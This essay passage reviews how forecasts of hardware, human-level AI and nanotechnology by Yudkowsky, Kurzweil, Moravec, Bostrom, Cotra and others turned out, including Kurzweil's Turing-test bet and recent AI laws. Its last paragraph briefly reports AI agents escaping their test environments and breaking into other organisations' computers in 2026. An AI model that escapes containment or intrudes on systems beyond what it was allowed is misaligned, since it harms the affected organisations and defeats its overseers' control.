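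The growth of computing power remained a worry because, as Yudkowsky said in 2001, it would let less careful people build AI. The remedy was again to have a theory of Friendliness ready in time. He had once wanted to speed up work on the theory and the AI as a single project, but after 2002 he insisted that the AI not be built until the theory was ready.

By October 2013, the institute's daily work had changed to match. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation does not seem to be dealing with Friendly AI on its own, so the institute's mission is to do it. He wanted to bring together people who could map the remaining theoretical problems, find money for them and hold research workshops. The one thing he still wanted done "as quickly as possible" was writing descriptions of the open problems, so that other people could start on them.

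Yudkowsky did not name another year to replace the nanotechnology deadline. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of "working to an unknown deadline".

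## How the dates turned out

Yudkowsky stopped naming years, but by December 2026 most of the years he and others had named were over. The hardware forecasts held up well, except for Kurzweil's. Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was wrong, and the nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared has not arrived.

### The hardware forecasts

Supercomputers reached most of the predicted speeds within a couple of years of the predicted date, and often early.

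| Author | Milestone (operations per second) | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004, for about $6 million |
| Bostrom | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | By October 2005 |
| Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Yudkowsky | 10¹⁷ | 2021 | 2018 |
| Legg | 10¹⁸ | 2020 | 2022 |

Hibbard's threshold of 10¹⁵ operations per second was expected in about 2010. IBM's Roadrunner reached it two years earlier, according to the standard supercomputer ranking, TOP500's *June 2008* (2008). TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) shows Japan's K Computer passing 10¹⁶. This works out to one doubling every 13 months from Bostrom's starting point in December 1997, close to the faster of his two rates.

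Growth then slowed, and between 2011 and 2022 the record doubled about every 19 months. The first machines to pass the next two milestones were Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Bostrom had doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond fifteen years, and the slowdown began about then.

Yudkowsky's teenage calculation is the clearest test of how well hardware speed can be used to predict a singularity. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and expected the singularity about three years after computers matched it. Computers reached that speed in 2018, three years early, but 2021 passed without a singularity. He had wrongly assumed that machines would begin doing research as soon as they were fast enough.

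Cheap computers also stayed near Moravec's curve. Grace (2015) read his graph as implying that a billion floating-point operations per second would cost about $1 in 2015, and estimated the actual price at $3. Prices were therefore two or three years behind his trend, which was still consistent with his forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in the 2020s. At Grace's price, hardware equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain already cost about $130,000 in 2015. She expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, whereas Moravec had based his date on when households could afford it.

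Kurzweil's forecasts assumed that growth would keep speeding up, and it did not. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The only direct check of this forecast is a blog post, Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), which puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. It compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per second. Graphics chips are a cheaper source of raw speed and would have narrowed the gap, but the forecast would still have been too high.

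### The dates for AI

Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 ended without a singularity, as did the ten years Goertzel counted from 2006. The Plan missed both its target dates, 2005 and 2010. Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's range in 2030 are still ahead, and recent progress has made them much easier to take seriously.

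Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to distrust all such dates. They distinguished "grind", the kind of progress that money and hard work reliably produce, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Moore's law is grind, so extending it gives a date for AI only if AI needs no new insights. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone would estimate when it would be solved. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026.

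Machines now supply some of the insight. Aaronson had guessed in his review of Kurzweil's book that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, but in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) he described several examples. One was a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that efficient programs cannot find even slightly better approximations for many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

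The same generation of models does worse at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

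AI models also still fail at some things most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Google researchers gave 18 models 544 such questions. The best five averaged 86% when credit required correct answers on every repeated attempt and on close variants of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Legg had named reasoning about images as a weakness a year earlier. A team applying his test for minimal AGI in late 2026 would soon have found a typical human ability that the machine lacked.

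Whether 2029 is right may therefore depend on the definition. Kurzweil's definition, an AI that can do everything a human can, is among the hardest to satisfy. If he is right about the year, it will be partly for the wrong reason, because he expected engineers to get the software by sending nanobots through the brain in the 2020s. Companies instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Legg came much closer in 2009, when he guessed that machine learning would become powerful enough without a full understanding of the cortex.

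### The wager on 2029

Kurzweil has a bet on his date with Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kapor predicted in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

- Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece.
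- The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking requirement is severe, because even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail it fairly often, as would one of the real people in its place. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, so a committee will have to decide. Kurzweil and Kapor can each sit on the committee or name someone to take their place, and those two members choose the third.

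Kurzweil has not tried to win on an easy version of the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript to show why, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Forecasters now favour Kurzweil. The Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) posed in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* stood at 85% in October 2025. A separate Metaculus question, about a long and adversarial test with well-informed judges, had a median date of May 2029, so Kurzweil has little margin if the committee is strict. The bet is only a partial check on his forecast, because a computer has to hide whatever it does better than people to pass, and two hours of chat would not reveal the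 faults that Epoch AI found in the models' work.

### The nanotechnology deadline

Yudkowsky gave molecular nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010, and Joy thought the breakthrough quite likely by 2020. As late as October 2005, Bostrom wrote that the field had "begun to pick up steam", with more money and attention. Both forecast dates have passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine that assembles copies of itself atom by atom, or a weapon based on one.

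The forecast was wrong because the technology does not exist. Humanity's survival alone would not have shown this, since the technology might have existed and gone unused by luck, and a war that killed everyone would have left no one to check the forecast. The trend that Yudkowsky had set aside pointed to about 2035, which has not yet arrived.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about the order. He expected that, without his own project, AI would come ten years after nanotechnology. AI is now far ahead, and the companies that developed it were not racing against nanotechnology. Anyone who had kept to the Plan's timetable to escape the danger from nanotechnology, which did not come, would have rushed to build a machine that Yudkowsky later considered almost certain to kill everyone.

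### How forecasters choose their dates

The eight cases are too few to show whether people can predict AI. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with dates. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range. This makes the predictions comparable but can be unfair. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, becomes a forecast for 2017, which has failed, although his range doesn't end for another four years.

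*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for everyone else's, excluding dates after 2100. The most likely reason for this wide spread is that AI forecasters get no feedback. People become good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, but no human-level AI had yet arrived.

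Forecasters often placed AI about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 were for AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed the same pattern. Three of the dates in this history also fit it: Yudkowsky's 2021 was 25 years away when he chose it, Legg's 2028 was 19, and the middle of Vinge's range was 24. A date twenty years away makes the work seem important but won't embarrass anyone soon. Still, the resemblance to failed predictions does not show that the later ones will fail, and someone who said "twenty years" in 2009 may yet be about right.

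Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had spoken at the Stanford symposium, suspected a more personal motive. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, he recalls that Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had collected predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, so Kelly gathered predicted dates for the singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. He proposed as a law that most of the favourable predictions people make about technology fall within their own lifetimes.

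Kelly's evidence was weak. He assumed a lifespan of 100 years, which is generous because it counts even 2045 as within the lifetime of Kurzweil, who will be 97 that year. His chart also gave 2004 for Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky, but both dates are the early ends of ranges, and Bostrom's was for hardware.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the author would live. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the author's expected death. If the idea were right, older forecasters should also expect AI much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, so age explained about 0.03% of the variation.

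Both tests count against Maes's version, in which the date comes just in time to save the forecaster. Kelly's law is looser because any date before the forecaster's death satisfies it. Most people who say "twenty years" will therefore satisfy it even if they have no hope of being rescued. AI Impacts adds that wishful thinking may be stronger in predictions about copying minds, because copying would save the forecaster's life directly.

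### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough short-range predictions for others to score him. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail, and volunteers have graded both descriptions.

| | For 2009 | For 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | 172 | 105 |
| Volunteers | 9 | 34 |
| Assessments | 531 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Undecided | 11% | 10% |
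| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | About 50% |

The volunteers worked through the statements in random order. A statement about 2009 counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific, though they admitted that it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. A second group, working without randomisation, was harsher and marked 57% false or weakly false.

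Kurzweil himself counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that he called 89 of them "entirely correct". Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement, because he did not seem to learn from his mistakes.

The forecasts for 2019 did worst on virtual reality. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, including that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that people would often prefer to meet virtually even when the other person was nearby. They rated his predictions that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption highest. Two of the false statements, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, came true temporarily in 2020 because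 of the pandemic.

Kurzweil's average error is a poor guide to his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, because AI has not lagged behind his predictions the way virtual reality has. Some readers of these results suggested that he is right about what will happen but a decade early, which would move the date to 2039, or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move it to 2059.

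### A forecast from 2020

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revived the comparison with the brain in her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors. Moravec and Bostrom had asked when a computer could run something like a brain, but training a neural network takes far more computing than using it, so Cotra asked when anyone could afford the training. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she started from the brain's computing power, estimated how much training a network of that capacity would need, and adjusted for better algorithms. She averaged five estimates of the requirement and got a median date in the 2050s.

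The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and to him that date now looks about twenty years too late. He thinks most of the report's assumptions held up. AI did improve mainly through more computing, and Cotra came close on both the price of computing and companies' willingness to pay for it. Her large mistake was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to grow by 30% each year, when according to figures from Epoch AI it tripled each year.

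Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on harder tasks. Progress on those tasks was faster, since researchers had more left to discover. She had acknowledged spending less time on this estimate than on any other.

The table shows what such an error does when the gap is about twelve orders of magnitude, the distance Alexander mentions.

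| | Cotra's expectation | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing, adjusted for better algorithms | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 22 years | 12 years |
| Delay from a thousandfold error about the target | 5 years | 3 years |

Moravec and Bostrom were right that a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date only a little. The rate of progress matters much more, and they had measured only the part that comes from cheaper hardware. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also contribute. AI companies now build data centres that cost far more than the $20 million machine Moravec thought too expensive for the purpose.

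When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one number was wrong. But 2030 has not arrived, and so far the new date matches only what many people in the field already believed. Cotra had also given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones those people now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as single fixed numbers.

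*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence. One of Cotra's five estimates used all the computing done by every animal nervous system during evolution, and nematode worms accounted for more than 90% of that total. According to *Contra*, a method that produces such a number is no longer connected to its subject, and averaging the number with better ones does not help. Alexander answers that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. He is right about the arithmetic, but if the date holds up because two bad estimates happen to balance, there is little reason to trust the method's next result.

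They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to object that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such break before 2026, but *Contra* points to models that spend extra computing on reasoning before they answer, which improved results without the usual growth in training. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, but he gave no date, so nobody can score him the same way.

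### What the extra time allowed

Yudkowsky's Plan allowed ten years at most, and he expected legislators to be too slow and too ignorant to help. They were slow, and the European Union's AI Act only began to apply, in stages, in 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

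These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, much like the reporting rule that Yudkowsky thought in 2008 might help. They do not require anyone to verify that an AI is Friendly, a task he had called impossible in 2001. Illinois has moved closer to Hibbard's inspectors with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

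It is unclear whether the rules work. In 2026 AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, in which case it would not cover such tests.
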